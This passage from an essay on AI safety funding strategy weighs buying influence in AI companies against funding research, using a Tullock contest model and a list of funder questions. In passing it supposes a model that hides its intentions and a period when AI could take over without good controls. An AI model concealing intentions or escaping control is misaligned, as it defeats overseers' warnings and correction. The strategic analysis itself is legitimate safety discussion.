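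Kulveit's reply does not make the tests wrong, but it suggests that funders could pay groups for choosing not to publish certain work or join certain companies. Outsiders will find it hard to check a group's claim that it made such a choice.

Two other replies asked for more power. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026) argues that better norms achieve little on their own, and that even a flawed regulator affects the world more than a polite blog post. It proposes that thinkers guide separate political and financial arms. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) suggests that safety-minded people may have been too few to win. If winning a struggle inside a company takes half the staff and only 5 percent share the aim, demanding more courage from them will not change the result.

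Both replies make plausible claims about how much power the task requires, but neither addresses Ngo's main evidence, that people who already had influence over AI companies used it to build the technology faster.

### How others adjust to safety work

Another argument from 2026 concerns how everyone else will change their behavior in response to safety work. An AI company has commercial reasons to invest in safety, because accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. It will keep spending until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on making its models stronger. Suppose it reaches this point at $10 million a year, and a donor then supplies $3 million of the same kind of work for free. The company can cut its own spending to $7 million, which leaves total safety spending at $10 million and gives the company $3 million more to spend on making its models stronger.

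Governments and the public adjust too. Alarming incidents make people worry, which leads to more precautions and then fewer incidents, after which people worry less. Safety effort from one source therefore reduces effort from others, just as a second heater makes a thermostat-controlled furnace run less. The attack on Hugging Face sharply increased worry, and companies responded with more safety effort of their own.

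This reasoning favors work such as ambitious alignment research, developing ways to verify a treaty, and political advocacy, which companies would not do on their own and which does not hide early warnings. Technology companies can also respond to advocacy by lobbying more, but lobbying costs them money, the public distrusts them, and a group with a plan ready may be very influential after a serious incident.

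Supporters of the argument accept its uncomfortable implication that preventing small accidents could do slight harm, if such accidents are what lead governments to act. This is a dangerous basis for a funding policy because nobody knows in advance which accidents will stay small, and a model that hides its intentions may give no warning. The argument includes an exception for the period when AI could take over without good controls, but people may not recognize that period when it begins.

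A company can also take more risk elsewhere because it has a safeguard. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars drove less carefully. A company with better monitoring might likewise release a stronger model than it otherwise would.

In positional work, a director achieves little by getting a company to do what its lawyers would have recommended a month later. Securing a precaution achieves more if the company would never have found it profitable and cannot quietly offset it by cutting another.

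### A model of the budget

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a safety group spends *x* on winning a decision while its rivals spend *y*, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the total:

influence = x / (x + y)

With *x* = 1 and *y* = 9, the group has a 10 percent chance. If it doubles its spending to 2, its chance rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. If the rivals then double theirs to 18, its chance falls to 2/20, which is 10 percent again.

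The formula, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, also predicts how much a contest will cost. If two equal sides each value victory at $100 million, each does best to spend $25 million, so together they spend half of what the winner gains. With ten equal sides, they spend $90 million in total.

Now give the group a budget of 10 to divide between position, *x*, and research, 10 − *x*. The rivals still spend 9. Each unit of research is worth 1 if the decision-makers adopt it and nothing if they do not. If they adopt it only when the group wins, the expected value is

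V = (10 − x) × x / (x + 9)

Spending nothing on position gives a value of zero because nobody uses the research. Spending everything on position also gives zero because there is no research to use. Between these extremes, the value is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

x² + 18x − 90 = 0

The positive solution is *x* = √171 − 9, or about 4.1. The group then produces 5.9 units of research and has a 31 percent chance of getting them adopted.

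Suppose instead that the decision-makers would adopt the research with probability *q* even if the group lost. The chance of adoption becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × *x*/(*x* + 9), and the same steps give

x = √(171 × (1 − q)) − 9

When *q* is one half, the best *x* is about 0.25. It reaches zero when 171 × (1 − *q*) = 81, or *q* = 10/19 (about 53 percent). Above that point, the group should spend everything on research.

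| Chance of adoption unaided | Best spending on position | Spending on research | Expected value | Value with no spending on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 9.75 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The best split between positional and public-good work depends heavily on whether others would adopt the research without help. Before spending much, a funder can learn something about this by asking the engineers who would have to use a method what adopting it would require. The funder can also make adoption more likely by paying to reduce those requirements.

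### What the model leaves out

The budget model assumes that rivals don't react to the group's spending. If they always spent nine times as much as the group, its chance of winning would stay at 10 percent however much it spent, and the plan to spend 4.1 on position would be worth 0.6 instead of 1.8. The group would do better to spend just enough to enter the contest and put the rest into research.

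Tullock's formula, in which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending, may be wrong for some contests. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out that it belongs to one of two basic families, and that in the other, success depends on the difference in spending. If both sides double their spending, from 1 against 9 to 2 against 18, the ratio stays the same but the difference grows from 8 to 16. A small group that starts an arms race therefore ends up worse off when success depends on the difference.

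Backlash is a separate problem from rival spending. If a campaign makes people suspicious of everything the group produces, spending on position lowers the chance that they would have adopted its research unaided. The model treats that chance as fixed, so it overstates the value of seeking position whenever the defenses Ngo describes are strong.

The person who wins the seat may also stop pushing for the research. Suppose the research has a 25 percent chance of being adopted without help, and a winning candidate has only a 50 percent chance of still pushing for it. The best amount to spend on position then falls from 2.3 to about 1.1. It would fall further if a winner who had changed sides might block the research.

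The model assumes that unused research does no harm, but some safety research makes AI more powerful. Accounting for that harm can justify spending more on position. Suppose each unit of research does damage worth 0.2, whether or not anyone adopts it for safety. If research has a 50 percent chance of being adopted without any spending on position, the best amount to spend on position rises from 0.25 to about 1.3, because research is now worth less. A funder should still look first for research with fewer harmful uses, since buying influence does not undo the damage.

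### Questions before buying influence

The arguments and the model suggest seven questions that a funder could ask about a particular seat, job or campaign:

1. *Which decision would the holder affect?* A veto over releases will not stop an accident during training. If the funder cannot name a decision, it is buying general power, which is the kind that outsiders trust least.
2. *Would the organization do the same thing anyway?* If it probably would, the money should go to research, or to making the method cheaper.
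3. *Who is the likely alternative?* Winning a seat gains little if, as in the New York primary, the main opponent wants similar rules.
4. *How will rivals respond?* A quiet technical appointment may provoke nobody, while a public campaign gives opponents a reason to raise money.
5. *Can the holder use the power and still keep it?* A director whom colleagues can remove after one difficult vote may have only a single chance to act, and needs good information to choose the right moment.
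6. *How would anyone know that the holder had changed?* The holder could publish in advance what would lead to a resignation, and people who do not depend on the same employer could review the record.
7. *Would the funder want others in its position to do the same?* One more safety researcher at a company may be useful even if a plan that sends most of the field there is not.

The answers will change as companies grow and governments act, so a funder should also set a date to revisit them, as Open Philanthropy did with its grant to OpenAI. An employee can do something similar by publishing any doubts about their employer, as Joe Carlsmith did.
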